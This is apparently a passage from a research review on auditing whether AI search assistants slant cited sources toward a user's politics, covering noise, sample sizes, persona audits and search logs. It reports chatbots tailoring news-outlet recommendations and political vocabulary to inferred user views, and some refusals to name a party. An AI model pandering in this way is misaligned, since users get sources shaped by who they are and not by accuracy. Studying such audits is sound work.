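Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) note in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* that computing infrastructure can add variation of its own. Rounding can depend on how a server groups requests, and a tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. *QRAE* (2026), a paper on search agents, compares two methods with matched random seeds but warns that the live search results could still vary between runs.

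The public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity offer no temperature setting, so only researchers who reach a model through a programming interface can control it. At temperature zero, the model gives one answer per prompt, but any change to the prompt might produce a different answer. If a cue that the user is conservative changes the citations, a remark about volunteering at an animal shelter might have changed them just as much. Researchers who use temperature zero therefore need to test many questions and include politically neutral cues for comparison.

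### Which stage the variation comes from

Gupta and colleagues studied this variation in a deployed assistant that answers questions about software products. They ran 739 questions ten times each with the same model, documents and settings. For each pair of runs that gave different answers, they looked for the first step where the runs diverged. In 43.9 percent of these pairs, the runs first diverged in their searches, most often because the model issued a different number of queries at the start. In 18.0 percent, the searches matched and the runs diverged in the final text. The remaining pairs mostly differed first in the model's reasoning, the number of steps or the choice of tools.

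The largest category is labeled "retrieval", but the document collection never changed, so this variation came from the model's decisions about what to search for. The method is also biased toward early steps. If two runs begin with different queries, the pair is counted under searching, even if the model would have written two different answers from the same documents.

In one system, the step that writes the answer adds almost no random variation. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) asked Reddit Answers, an AI search tool for Reddit discussions, each of 10,000 questions three times. For questions drawn from large communities, 41.8 percent of pairs of runs retrieved exactly the same posts, and the answers were nearly identical in 89.6 percent of those pairs. When the posts differed, the answers were nearly identical in only one of 8,657 pairs.

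Busch-Geertsema and colleagues recorded the search queries that ChatGPT and Perplexity reported when asked 200 questions in two countries, with 50 runs per question in each country. Of the 400 sets of runs for each system, ChatGPT kept to a single query across all 50 runs in only 2, compared with 298 for Perplexity.

Two runs gave more similar answer lists when they shared a query. On a scale from 0 to 1, their similarity score was higher by 0.06 on ChatGPT and 0.12 on Perplexity, so new queries account for some of the variation. But ChatGPT runs with the same query scored only 0.77 when they cited different domains, and 0.82 when they cited the same ones. If queries and sources explained all the variation, the second score would be close to 1.

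They also found that, of about 113,000 pairs of ChatGPT runs with the same query, 64 percent cited different sets of domains. The search engine may have returned different pages, or the model may have chosen differently from the same ones. They could not separate these explanations, and they caution that the queries and sources they could see are an incomplete record.

Replaying saved searches shows how much citations vary because of generation alone, since the retrieved material stays the same. *CITECHOICE* (2026) did this to test how the presentation of documents affects citations. When the model regenerated an answer from identical material, whether it cited a given source changed in 15 percent of cases.

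The arms of a swap test can have different amounts of noise, which affects how to interpret the results. Suppose the cue shifts the citations by 0.1 through the queries and by another 0.1 through the reader. The reader's effect is easier to detect because it is measured with the documents held fixed, whereas the effect through the queries is harder to distinguish from the variation in live results. A study with too few runs could find only the reader's effect and wrongly conclude that the queries do not matter. Reporting a margin of error for each stage guards against this mistake better than reporting which effects were statistically significant.

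### Testing a persona effect against the noise floor

The basic comparison is between pairs of runs with the same persona and pairs with different personas. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues use a formula for comparing two assistants that works equally well for two personas:

Persona effect on overlap = ½ (S_LL + S_RR) − S_LR

S_LL is the average overlap between two of the progressive's runs, S_RR is the same for the conservative, and S_LR is the average overlap between a progressive run and a conservative run. Suppose, in an invented example, that these are 0.42, 0.38 and 0.31. The same-persona average is 0.40, so the persona accounts for a drop of 0.09. A researcher who ran each persona once and found an overlap of 0.31 might claim that the persona had changed most of the sources, although most of that difference would also appear between two runs of the same persona.

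The formula shows whether the sources differ, but not in which direction. To measure slant, the researcher also has to compare the average lean score of the conservative's runs on each question with the average for the progressive's runs.

The two personas' runs should alternate in random order, so that changes in the index or the model affect both equally. In Sielinski's data, nationalgeographic.com received about 3 percent of Gemini's citations on bird feeders on the first of the nine days and almost none on the others. If one persona had asked on the first day and the other on the second, that difference would have looked like an effect of the persona. ChatGPT's switch to a fallback model could create the same kind of false difference if one persona's runs all came first.

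A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed. The researcher shuffles the persona labels among the runs of each question, recalculates the average gap in lean, and repeats this thousands of times. If only 1 percent of the shuffles give a gap at least as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. The labels are shuffled within each question because some questions bring up more right-leaning sources than others, regardless of who asks. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues ran a similar test on country labels. With the real labels, switching country lowered similarity by more than 0.10 in 42 of 600 combinations of question and system. In 200 shuffles, no combination showed a drop that large.

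Shuffling individual runs tests whether the persona mattered for the questions in the study. To generalize to similar questions, the researcher has to treat each question as one observation, calculating one gap per question and randomly reversing the sign of some of the gaps in each shuffle. Jiang and colleagues used paired question-level tests to compare two ChatGPT models.

### How many runs and questions a study needs

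The following example is illustrative, since none of these studies measured how much lean scores vary between runs. Suppose the standard deviation of the lean score is 0.4 per run. That is what four citations would produce if each one independently had a 32 percent chance of leaning right, a 32 percent chance of leaning left and otherwise came from the center. The researcher wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 between two personas at the usual 5 percent significance level. The number of independent runs needed for each persona is

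n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.4² / 0.1² ≈ 251

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. Because the difference is squared, halving it quadruples the number of runs. A difference of 0.4 would take about 16 runs per persona, while 0.05 would take about 1,005. Less noise also reduces the number of runs needed. If fixing the documents halved the standard deviation to 0.2, 63 runs per persona would be enough to detect a difference of 0.1.

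Schulte and colleagues recommend at least seven or eight runs per question to estimate how often a brand or source appears. But eight runs per persona on a single question would detect only a very large difference in lean.

The 251 runs also have to be independent, and repeated runs of one question are not independent evidence about questions in general. The intraclass correlation measures this dependence as the share of the total variance that lies between questions. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses it to separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Suppose the two personas get different questions, with ten runs of each question, and the intraclass correlation is 0.2. The variance of each persona's average is then 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large as with independent runs, so 251 runs provide as much information as about 90 independent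 ones.

Giving both personas the same questions removes much of this problem, because a question that always brings up left-leaning sources does so for both. But the persona may still matter more for some questions than for others. Suppose its effect averages 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions. With 25 questions and ten runs per persona on each, this variation lowers the chance of detecting the effect from 80 percent to less than half. Spreading each persona's 250 runs over 125 questions, two on each, raises it to about 70 percent. Unlimited runs on the original 25 questions would do no better, so once a study has a few runs per question, money is better spent on more questions.

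Repeated runs can also be less independent than they look. *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (2026) points out that runs may share stored search results or other data on the provider's servers. If the second run reuses the first run's results, the two will agree more than they would on different days, and the noise floor will look too low. Spreading the runs over several days, with both personas on each day, reduces this risk.

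### Holding the web still

Holding the search results constant removes variation that setting the temperature and seed cannot. *TaxoBench* (2026) tests how well AI systems find and organize research papers. With the input fixed, one of its main scores had a standard deviation of at most 0.43 percentage points over three runs for all 12 models. The scores varied more when the systems had to find the papers themselves. But these scores are averages over many tasks, and individual citations can still change, as they did in *CITECHOICE*.

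The simplest method is to save the search results and the text of the pages they link to, then give the model the same material every time. This preserves what a real search engine returned on a particular day. But saved results may not match a new query, so this method suits tests of how the model uses the results it is given better than tests in which it searches freely.

A local index avoids that problem. The researcher collects a large set of documents and runs a search engine over them, which can answer any query and always returns the same results for the same query. The drawback is that the researcher chooses both the documents and the ranking method. A collection with few right-leaning outlets would limit how far any persona could shift the citations. A home-built engine may also respond differently from a commercial one when "election integrity" replaces "voter suppression" in a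 query, and the experiment is partly meant to measure that response.

A caching proxy sits between the assistant and a live search engine, stores the engine's first response to each query, and returns it whenever the same query is repeated. The results and ranking are still real, and the model can search for anything. But the proxy can only return stored results when a query is repeated exactly. In the data from Busch-Geertsema and colleagues, only about a quarter of the pairs of ChatGPT runs shared a query, so most new runs of a similar system would send at least some queries to the live web. The proxy also has to keep separate copies for each account and location. Otherwise, two users who sent the same query would both get whichever results arrived first, which would erase any personalization by the search engine.

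All three methods require control over the search tool, which researchers do not have on ChatGPT's website. They can instead connect a model to a search tool through a programming interface, but this system may cite different pages from the consumer product. To measure the difference, Jiang and colleagues sent the same questions to OpenAI's programming interface 20 times each, with web search on, and combined the responses with as many as five pages of Google results per question. The combined set contained only 26 to 28 percent of the pages, and about half of the websites, that ChatGPT's website had cited.

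Saved search results also capture only one moment. If the researcher saves them the day a court strikes down a voter ID law, both personas will get pages about the ruling, and the gap between their citations may be unusually small or large. Saving results on several days and running both personas on each set shows whether the effect depends on the day's news.

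## Audits that change the user and record the citations

An end-to-end audit changes the information an AI search system has about the user, asks a question and records the sources in the answer. It measures the total effect of that change across all stages of the system, and it works on commercial products whose search tools outsiders cannot control. Three audits from 2026 varied the user's politics and recorded which news outlets chatbots recommended, which types of publisher the chatbots cited, and which party they advised the user to vote for. None measured the difference in political slant between the sources cited to conservative users and those cited to progressive users.

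### The lean that every user gets

To judge whether a system tilts its sources toward a user, we need to know what it cites for users in general. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, measured this baseline with data from AI Search Arena, a site where visitors ask a question, compare answers from two AI search models and can vote for the better one. The data covered 24,069 conversations from March to May 2025 and 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The answers contained 366,087 citations, 9.0 percent of them to news outlets.

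Yang rated outlets by the party of the people who shared them on Twitter, using data from more than 1.5 million users whose accounts researchers had matched to voter records. Scores run from −1, for an outlet that mostly Democrats shared, to +1, for one that mostly Republicans shared. Outlets below −0.33 count as left-leaning and those above +0.33 as right-leaning.

| Provider | Left-leaning share of news citations | Right-leaning share | Lean score |
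|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 0.3% | −0.14 |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 1.2% | −0.22 |
| Google | 26.3% | 0.8% | −0.26 |

Right-leaning outlets are almost absent from all three. The center category is broad enough to include the New York Times, CNN and the Guardian, so a narrower definition would probably show a stronger left lean. OpenAI's models come closest to zero partly because they rely on news agencies. Reuters and the Associated Press received 35 percent of these models' news citations.

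The baseline does not lean left everywhere. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) used a national survey to rate Icelandic outlets by the political leaning of their audiences. Of 153 references to those outlets in web-search answers, 57 percent were to outlets with right-leaning audiences. *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (2025) compared three models with Google News on 24 global topics and found that GPT-4o-Mini put more emphasis on right-leaning sources. The lean depends on the country, the rating method and the point of comparison, so an audit of personas needs a baseline measured on the same system with the same questions.

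Yang also expected political questions to bring up more politically charged sources but found no significant link. Most visitors asked about subjects such as technology, sports and entertainment, so the data are limited evidence about questions like the one on voter ID.

The votes are weak evidence against the conjecture that training on user approval could teach a model to cite outlets the user already trusts. In the 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news and the visitor picked a winner, neither the share of left-leaning outlets nor the share of right-leaning ones was significantly linked to the choice, while longer answers tended to win. The evidence is weak partly because Yang did not know the visitors' politics, so opposite preferences among conservatives and progressives could have canceled out. Right-leaning outlets were also so rare that few visitors had the chance to prefer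 an answer because it cited one.

Yang cannot tell which stage produces the lean, but summarizes earlier audits of Google that offer one clue. Google's results leaned left for users of different politics and under different personalization settings, but the lean varied with the queries people typed. In a traditional search engine, users' politics can affect the results through the words they type, whereas in an AI search system the model chooses the query's words.

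### Outlets recommended after a political conversation

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026), in *AI Pandering*, tested whether chatbots adapt to politics that a user never states. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, played the user, with five personas, from a progressive activist to a right-wing populist, and three tones: confrontational, curious and sympathetic. The researchers ran each of the 15 combinations 100 times, with ChatGPT-4o and with Grok.

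Each simulated user argued about immigration, elections and vaccines over many turns. On elections, the mainstream conservative defended voter ID as a reasonable safeguard, while the mainstream liberal argued that many such laws suppress voting. The chatbot therefore had to infer the user's politics from positions and vocabulary, as it would with many real users.

Both chatbots recommended different news outlets to different personas. For Grok, Bisbee and colleagues broke the recommendations down by the outlet's AllSides rating:

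| Outlet's rating | Share going to the two liberal personas | To the centrist | To the two conservative personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Lean Left | 63% | 24% | 13% |
| Center | 36% | 25% | 38% |
| Lean Right | 9% | 9% | 82% |
| Right | 3% | 2% | 95% |

Without tailoring, each row would be roughly 40, 20 and 40 percent. The row for outlets rated Center is close to that, and tailoring increases toward both ends of the rating scale. But each row adds up to 100 percent, so the table shows who received each kind of outlet, not what mix one user received. If Grok recommended few outlets rated Right, a conservative's list could still consist mostly of centrist ones. The figures therefore can't be converted into a lean score for each persona.

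Both systems adjusted their recommendations to the user, but from different baselines. Grok recommended conservative outlets, particularly Fox News, to a wider range of personas than ChatGPT did, while ChatGPT recommended liberal and centrist outlets more widely.

A citation points to a particular page that supports a claim, whereas a chatbot can recommend an outlet such as Fox News from memory. The study's supplement gives detailed settings for the simulated users but no search setting for ChatGPT or Grok. If search was off, the entire difference came from the model, because there were no queries or documents. If it was on, any stage could have contributed. The study does show that both models can infer a user's politics from conversation and match outlets to it. A model needs that ability to slant its citations toward the user, but it may not use it when searching.

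The tailoring extended to subjects with no political content. The most liberal of the five personas received 39 percent of ChatGPT's recommendations of health-food and vegan restaurants, compared with 20 percent under an equal split. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that the models learned such associations from their training data, without political intent by the developer. The same associations could plausibly affect a model's choice between two newspapers.

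The size of the effect also varied by topic. After the conversations, the researchers asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT explicitly rejected the claim in about 60 to 70 percent of its answers to the most conservative persona and in more than 85 percent of its answers to centrists and liberals. When they asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, it said no to almost everyone, so an audit with only vaccine questions would have found almost no difference between personas.

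Bisbee and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound, because the simulated users expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do. As a check, they examined WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. In several hundred thousand conversations, only 3 users called themselves conservative and 39 called themselves liberal, and too few had asked for news sources to compare the recommendations. The researchers instead scored the wording of users and chatbot from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), using 60 pairs of partisan terms such as "voter fraud" and "voter suppression." They excluded conversations in which the user had asked for a particular perspective.

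Across 7,674 conversations, a one-point difference in the user's score was associated with a 0.32-point difference in ChatGPT's score. Controlling for topic, country and model version hardly changed the figure, and it was 0.42 when comparing conversations by the same user. ChatGPT tends to repeat the political vocabulary it receives. If it does the same when it writes search queries, a user who says "voter suppression" will get results for that phrase. The WildChat scores don't show whether this happens, because they cover only the text of the answers.

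### Publisher types cited to users with a stored profile

In *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, Mochizuki and Noguchi (2026) recorded the citations that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave in May 2026 when answering questions about political parties with web search on. The system prompt described the user as a neutral person who knows little about politics, a well-informed progressive or a well-informed conservative. They collected 3,861 answers across 33 question templates, five American and eight Japanese parties, three user profiles and three models.

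They sorted the cited pages by publisher, separating the website of the party in question, rival parties' websites, platforms and self-published sites, media and companies, and universities and governments. The mix was nearly identical for the three profiles. In the American data, a test for any difference gave p = .579, so differences at least as large would be common if the profile had no effect. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was .020. The Japanese data gave p = .260 and V = .019.

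This result is compatible with extreme political slant. Suppose the conservative's answer cites four right-leaning newspapers and the progressive's cites four left-leaning ones. The lean scores are +1 and −1, the widest gap possible, but all eight citations count as media, so the two answers have the same mix of publisher types. The study shows that a profile does not noticeably push these systems from, say, news outlets toward party websites, but it provides no evidence about which news outlets they choose.

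The questions also left the user's politics little chance to affect the citations. A typical one asks for a party's current position on economic regulation and free markets, and the party's own website is an obvious place to look. GPT-5 took 67.2 percent of its American citations from party websites. An open question about the effects of voter ID laws has no equivalent official source, so the model has to choose among competing accounts.

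Mochizuki and Noguchi also checked whether citations changed when the user's ideology matched the party's. GPT-5 showed no significant difference. Gemini and Claude did in the American data, but the effects were small (V = .086 and .103). A single test compared matched and mismatched conservatives and progressives, and these groups asked about different parties. The choice of party had a large effect on the sources throughout the study, so it may explain some or all of the difference.

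The three providers do not disclose the search results behind their citations, so the researchers used the top ten results from Brave Search, an independent search engine, as a stand-in. They compared the share of party websites in those results with the share among the citations.

How to interpret that comparison depends on which queries the researchers sent to Brave, which the paper does not specify. If they sent the user's question, Brave's results should be roughly the same for every model, and the comparison gives no information about query rewriting. If they sent the queries that each model wrote, differences between models in Brave's results would point to those queries, because the search engine is the same. The second possibility fits better, because the results did differ by model and the researchers suggest that some models write queries that fail to find party websites. Even then,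 Brave's results show only what the queries could have found on one engine, and a page that Brave missed may have been among the results the model actually received.

Mochizuki and Noguchi conclude that the profile did not affect the difference between results and citations either. Their numbers are less clear for GPT-5's American answers, where the average difference in the share of party websites was 40.1 percentage points for the neutral profile, 36.4 for the conservative and 29.5 for the progressive. With 165 questions per profile, the gap between the highest and lowest figures is nearly three times its standard error, if the answers are independent. But this is the most striking case among 18 combinations of country, model and profile, and some large differences will arise by chance. If the gap is real, one explanation is that the profile changed the queries while the final mix of publishers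 stayed about the same. The recorded queries would show whether this happened.

### Party recommendations in Japan's 2026 election

The largest of the three audits concerns voting advice. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, sent 36,300 prompts to five models during the last week of Japan's lower house campaign in February 2026. Two of the five were versions of Grok 4.1 Fast with different search tools. Each prompt described an invented voter by gender, region and urban or rural home, and included instructions to search for current information and pick one of 11 parties. Prompts outside the control group also included the voter's opinion on one of 12 issues.

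Opinions produced swings of 50 to 98 percentage points in how often a model recommended a party, compared with 0.5 to 7.0 points for demographic attributes. Models recommended the Communist Party 37 to 98 points more often to voters who opposed amending the constitution than to voters who gave no opinion. Support for a lower consumption tax had a smaller effect, changing the Communist Party's share of recommendations by less than 8 points in every model.

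These swings are not citation slant, and much of the effect is what the user asked for, since a person who wants to know which party to choose should get an answer that depends on their opinions. Among the left-wing parties, the models mostly chose the Communist Party, which is surprising because at least one other party shared each of its left-leaning positions.

Miyazaki and Hall attribute this to the sources available to the models. The Communist Party keeps its website, jcp.or.jp, fully open, including the online edition of its newspaper, while major Japanese news outlets block AI crawlers. Jcp.or.jp was the second most cited domain for GPT-5 Mini and for the version of Grok that searched only the web. Party websites were the most common type of source in 42.2 percent of GPT-5 Mini's answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash included links in only 0.1 percent of its answers, so its sources remain unknown.

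But the researchers report the citations by model, not by the voter's opinion, so their figures can't show whether left-wing voters received more links to the Communist Party than right-wing voters did. A study of citation slant would need that comparison. Even if left-wing voters did receive more of these links, the model might have chosen its recommendation first and then cited the party's website to explain it.

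Two further comparisons hold the model fixed and change what it can search. One version of Grok 4.1 Fast searched only the web, and the other also searched posts on X. With the wider search, X became the most cited domain, and the share of answers that relied mainly on national newspapers fell from 48.0 to 41.2 percent. Recommendations changed little on average. The Communist Party lost 1.0 percentage point and the governing Liberal Democrats 1.4, while Reiwa, a smaller left-wing party, gained 1.9.

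That average combines larger changes in opposite directions. Opposition to nuclear power raised the Communist Party's share by 91 points when Grok searched only the web, and by 67 when it also searched X. For voters who wanted social insurance contributions based on ability to pay, the effect rose from 86 to 96 points. Changing the available sources can therefore affect users differently even when the average recommendation barely changes. The comparison also shows that citations and recommendations can change by very different amounts, so measuring one is a poor substitute for measuring the other.

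The other comparison turned search off. In March 2026, after the election, Miyazaki and Hall repeated the experiment with and without web search. Without it, left-leaning opinions still made all four of the earlier models they retested more likely to recommend the Communist Party, although the effect weakened substantially in Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini. They also tested newer models, with 100 voter profiles each:

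| Model | Effect of left-leaning opinions on Communist Party recommendations, with search | Without search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +56 points | +60 points |
| Grok 4.20 | +46 points | +40 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +43 points | +42 points |

A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused to answer 96 of 100 prompts without search.

Pages retrieved during the conversation can't be the main cause of a preference that persists when the model retrieves nothing. The party's open website may still have contributed through the training data, but this experiment can't test that. The comparison also can't measure slant in citations directly, because an answer written without search has no retrieved pages to cite. But it suggests that a model can begin its search with a favored conclusion, which might influence both its queries and its choice of sources.

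Refusals complicate the comparison with the control group, voters who gave no opinion. GPT-5 Mini declined to name a party for 55.3 percent of these voters, compared with 21.1 percent of voters with right-leaning opinions and 16.4 percent of those with left-leaning ones. The control group's recommendations therefore come from the minority of cases in which the model named a party.

### How the form of the cue changes the result

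The audits differ in how they told the model about the user as well as in what they measured.

| Study | Cue | Outcome | Difference between users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisbee and colleagues | Views expressed over a long conversation | Recommended news outlets | Large |
| Mochizuki and Noguchi | Profile in the system prompt | Types of publisher cited | None detected overall |
| Miyazaki and Hall | One stated opinion | Recommended party | Up to 98 points |
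| Miyazaki and Hall | Stated gender, region and area | Recommended party | Mostly small |

This table does not show that conversations influence models more than stored profiles do. Bisbee and colleagues might have found the same differences with a profile in the system prompt, and Mochizuki and Noguchi might have found large differences if they had scored the lean of the outlets.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* varies the form of the cue while keeping the questions and models the same. The study conveyed a user's gender, age or race in six ways. Four used a name or an explicit statement, placed in either the system prompt or the user's message. The other two used a conversation history, taken from either real people or a language model. The study put 1,666 questions to seven models and collected about 10.5 million responses.

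The way an audit signals a user's gender can change its result. In one example, the model Gemma 3 answered yes to a health question when given no information about the user. When the message stated the user's gender, the model answered no to women, men and non-binary people. When given only a name, it answered yes to the man and no to the others. When given a conversation history, it answered yes to everyone. A researcher who tested only names would report that the model answers men differently, while one who tested only conversation histories would report no difference.

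Average responses were similar across cues, but the differences between groups depended on the cue, and explicit statements tended to produce larger differences than subtler cues. No substitute consistently reproduced the effects of real conversation histories, which the researchers consider the most realistic cue because every message after the first in a chat has a history behind it. The study covered demographic groups and did not involve web search, so its results might not carry over to political cues and citations. Still, stating "the user is a conservative" in an audit may well overstate the effect on someone whose politics the model has to infer.

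In a search system, the form of the cue probably also affects which stage responds to it. A name gives the model hardly any words to put in a query. A statement such as "I'm a conservative" gives it one word, which it may not use. An opinion about voter fraud supplies a search phrase, and a long conversation supplies many, perhaps along with outlets that the user or the model mentioned earlier. Opinions and conversations are therefore more likely to act through the queries, while a bare label may act more on the choice among retrieved pages. This is a prediction, as no published audit of citations appears to have compared these forms.

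A product with a separate query writer might give a stored profile only to that component, or only to the one that writes the answer. The audit by Mochizuki and Noguchi covers whatever arrangement each provider uses, and outsiders cannot tell which one that is.

Stating an opinion on the subject of the question can also change what the user wants to know, so some tailoring is legitimate. An audit can largely avoid that problem by having the user mention volunteering for a political party and then ask an unrelated political question.

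Miyazaki and Hall accessed their models through programming interfaces, which can return different sources from the consumer product. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that ChatGPT's web version favors established and licensed media, while the programming interface tends to suggest Wikipedia and more specialized sites. If the web version draws on a narrower set of outlets, a persona cue could change its citations less.

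### What the finished answer reveals about the stage

Even an ideal audit, with a neutral question, a realistic cue about the user and many repeated runs on the consumer product, would measure only the cue's total effect on the citations. This is enough to show that users receive different sources because of who they are, and to compare products or track one product over time.

Citations omit much of what an AI search system did before answering. *The Attribution Crisis* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,000 real conversations with these systems. Gemini fetched no web pages for 34 percent of its responses, and GPT-4o fetched none for 24 percent. Perplexity's Sonar visited about ten relevant pages per query but cited only some of them. If a conservative and a progressive get different citations from Sonar, the uncited pages it visited might be the same for both or entirely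 different.

An auditor without access to the system's internals can narrow down the source of the slant somewhat. Asking for a list of trustworthy outlets with search turned off shows whether the model itself associates outlets with the user's politics. Pasting the same ten articles into both users' conversations, and telling the assistant to use nothing else, tests the generation step without requiring access to the search tool. Keeping the queries the same is harder, because the assistant may rewrite an exact phrase it is asked to search for or run additional searches, and the auditor can't confirm what it did without a record of the queries.

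A total effect of zero is also ambiguous. Suppose a conservative's queries shift the retrieved documents 0.20 to the right compared with a progressive's, and the model, trained to avoid one-sided answers, picks citations that cancel the shift. The audit finds no slant. If an update later makes the model cite the top results without balancing them, the 0.20 gap appears in the citations even though the queries have not changed. Auditors would date the problem to the update, but they would have found it earlier if they had recorded the queries.

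## Logs of the searches that deployed assistants run

To see how an assistant arrived at its citations, a researcher needs a trace, meaning a log of what the system did between the question and the answer. A trace complete enough to explain a gap between two users would contain the following for every run:

| Item in the trace | What stays unclear without it |
|---|---|
| Full prompt, with the system prompt, the conversation and any memories | Whether the persona cue reached the model |
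| Every search query, in order | Whether the cue changed the searches |
| Account and location data sent to the search engine | Whether the engine treated the two users differently |
| Every result, with its rank and text | Whether the reader had the same pages to choose from |
| Pages opened | What the model read in full |
| Pages cited | Whether there is a gap at all |
| Time and exact model version | Whether the web or the model changed between runs |

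A developer interface lets a program send prompts to a model and receive structured data. The researcher writes the prompt and picks the model, so those parts of the trace are mostly available. The researcher can see the rest only if the provider returns it.

### What the developer interfaces return

OpenAI's current guide to web search lists three actions that can appear in a response: searching the web, opening a page, and looking for text within a page. Only reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, support the last two. The record of a search "usually (but not always)" includes its queries. On request, the response also lists every web address the model consulted, often more than it cites, but the guide doesn't mention ranks.

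Anthropic's *Web search tool* returns each query along with the address, title and age of each result. The text of the results is encrypted, so researchers can't read it. They can send it back to continue the conversation, but the interface rejects it if they have changed it. In newer versions of the tool, Claude can write code that filters the results before reading them, so the log may include pages the model never received. Researchers can avoid this by having Claude call the search tool directly.

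Google returns Gemini's search queries and the pages it cites. The part of the response labeled as the search result contains only a box of suggested searches, so the response doesn't show pages that the search found but Gemini didn't cite. In another response format, Google gives each source as a redirect link with the site's name beside it.

Perplexity has a search interface that returns results for queries the developer writes. According to TanStack, which makes software for connecting to it, each result has a title, a URL, a snippet of text and sometimes dates. Researchers can use the interface to replay queries, but not to see which queries Perplexity's own assistant wrote for a particular answer.

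| Interface | Queries | Results | Pages opened | Pages cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Usually | Addresses on request | Yes, with reasoning models | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Address, title and age; text encrypted | No separate step in basic search | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Search suggestions only | Not shown | Yes |
| Perplexity's search interface | The developer writes them | Address, title, snippet, dates | Does not apply | Does not apply |

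### Mistakes that an incomplete log can cause

In the 2025 conversations that Strauss and colleagues examined, most models' logs appeared to list only the relevant pages the models had visited, and OpenAI seemed to trim its logs most strictly. Such trimming can make a difference in how the model judges pages look like a difference in retrieval. Suppose the search engine returns the same ten pages to both users, but the persona cue changes which ones the model finds relevant, and the log keeps only those. The two logs will then list different pages, and a researcher who takes them for the full results will wrongly attribute the difference to the search engine or the queries.

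Missing and mislabeled queries cause other errors. In *Responses API*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that 5 of 10 logged searches listed sources but no query. Another post, *Web_search_call returns wrong query when multiple searches are performed*, describes a question about planned changes to sales tax in Austria and Romania. The log contained two searches with different sources but the same query, about Austria. In an audit of personas, identical queries with different results would wrongly suggest that the search engine was tailoring its results to the user. These are single reports, and OpenAI may have fixed both problems, but researchers should check for them in their own logs.

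Google's interface hides uncited results, so when two users' queries are identical but their citations differ, the log doesn't show whether the search engine or the reader caused the difference. Mochizuki and Noguchi used Brave Search as a stand-in for the hidden results, but another engine's results only approximate Google's.

Rank also matters, though perhaps less than expected. Jiang and colleagues compared cited and uncited pages in the data that ChatGPT's website received. In a random pair from the same run, the cited page ranked higher about 56 percent of the time with GPT-5.3 and 62 percent with GPT-5.5, where 50 percent would mean rank made no difference. Pages ranked below 15th were cited 24 and 19 percent of the time, respectively. A log of only the top ten results would therefore miss some cited pages. If a log omits ranks, researchers may be unable to tell why two users who got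 the same ten pages in different orders saw different citations.

### Queries recorded on ChatGPT's website

Jiang and colleagues give unusually detailed academic evidence about the queries a consumer assistant writes. They did not vary the user, but their data show how much the query step can affect which sources are available.

The number of searches depends heavily on the model. GPT-5.3 Instant averaged 1.06 queries per answer, while GPT-5.4 Thinking averaged 11.82 and searched in more than one round in 71 percent of runs. The comparison is rough because the two models answered different sets of questions. But a persona cue has many more chances to affect the searches when a model writes twelve queries instead of one.

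Some queries use the command "site:" to restrict a search to one website. GPT-5.4 Thinking used it in 25 percent of its first-round queries and 55 percent of later ones. If a model searched a conservative outlet's website for one user and a progressive outlet's for the other, it would have picked the outlets before seeing any results. Searching in both sides' vocabulary would not fix that slant, because it would come from the restriction rather than the wording.

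Query rewriting can also change the language of the sources. When users asked questions in Chinese, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant searched only in English in about two thirds of runs. The older GPT-5.2 Instant searched in both Chinese and English in 97 percent of runs. The question sets differed here too, but a model update could plausibly change which countries' outlets a user sees even if the search engine stays the same.

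Even this record lacks the queries for 261 of 1,600 GPT-5.3 runs. If queries went missing more often for one persona than for the other, the remaining runs would not give a fair comparison of the two.

### ChatGPT's memory and its search queries

OpenAI has said since April 2025 that ChatGPT's memory can influence its searches. In its original example, quoted by Goodwin in *ChatGPT releases Memory with Search*, a user asks for nearby restaurants they would like. If ChatGPT has stored in memory that the user is vegan and lives in San Francisco, it may search for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, says that ChatGPT may use relevant details from memory, such as location and dietary preferences, to write a better query.

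Neither example is political, and OpenAI does not say whether ChatGPT would treat a user's party as relevant to a question about voter ID. But ChatGPT could get the party from its memory, which can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), which studies ChatGPT's memory using records donated by users, distinguishes memories that a user asks for from those the model infers and stores by itself. A user who never asked ChatGPT to remember their politics may therefore still have a persona cue in memory.

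ChatGPT sometimes lists the chats, memories or files that contributed to an answer. OpenAI warns that this list may be incomplete, so memory may have affected an answer even when the list is empty. When the list includes a memory about the user's politics, the user still can't tell whether it changed the search query, the choice of citations or only the tone.

Temporary chats allow a cleaner comparison. Before starting one, the user can choose whether it draws on existing memories, custom instructions and plugins, and the chat does not add to the memory. An auditor can therefore ask the same question many times from one account, alternating between personalized and unpersonalized chats. In ordinary chats, the memory might change during the study because ChatGPT's improved memory updates continually.

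This comparison measures the total effect of everything stored in the account. To test a political memory alone, the auditor needs two accounts that differ only in that memory. Neither comparison separates the stages, because OpenAI describes no setting that makes memory available for writing queries but not for writing the answer.

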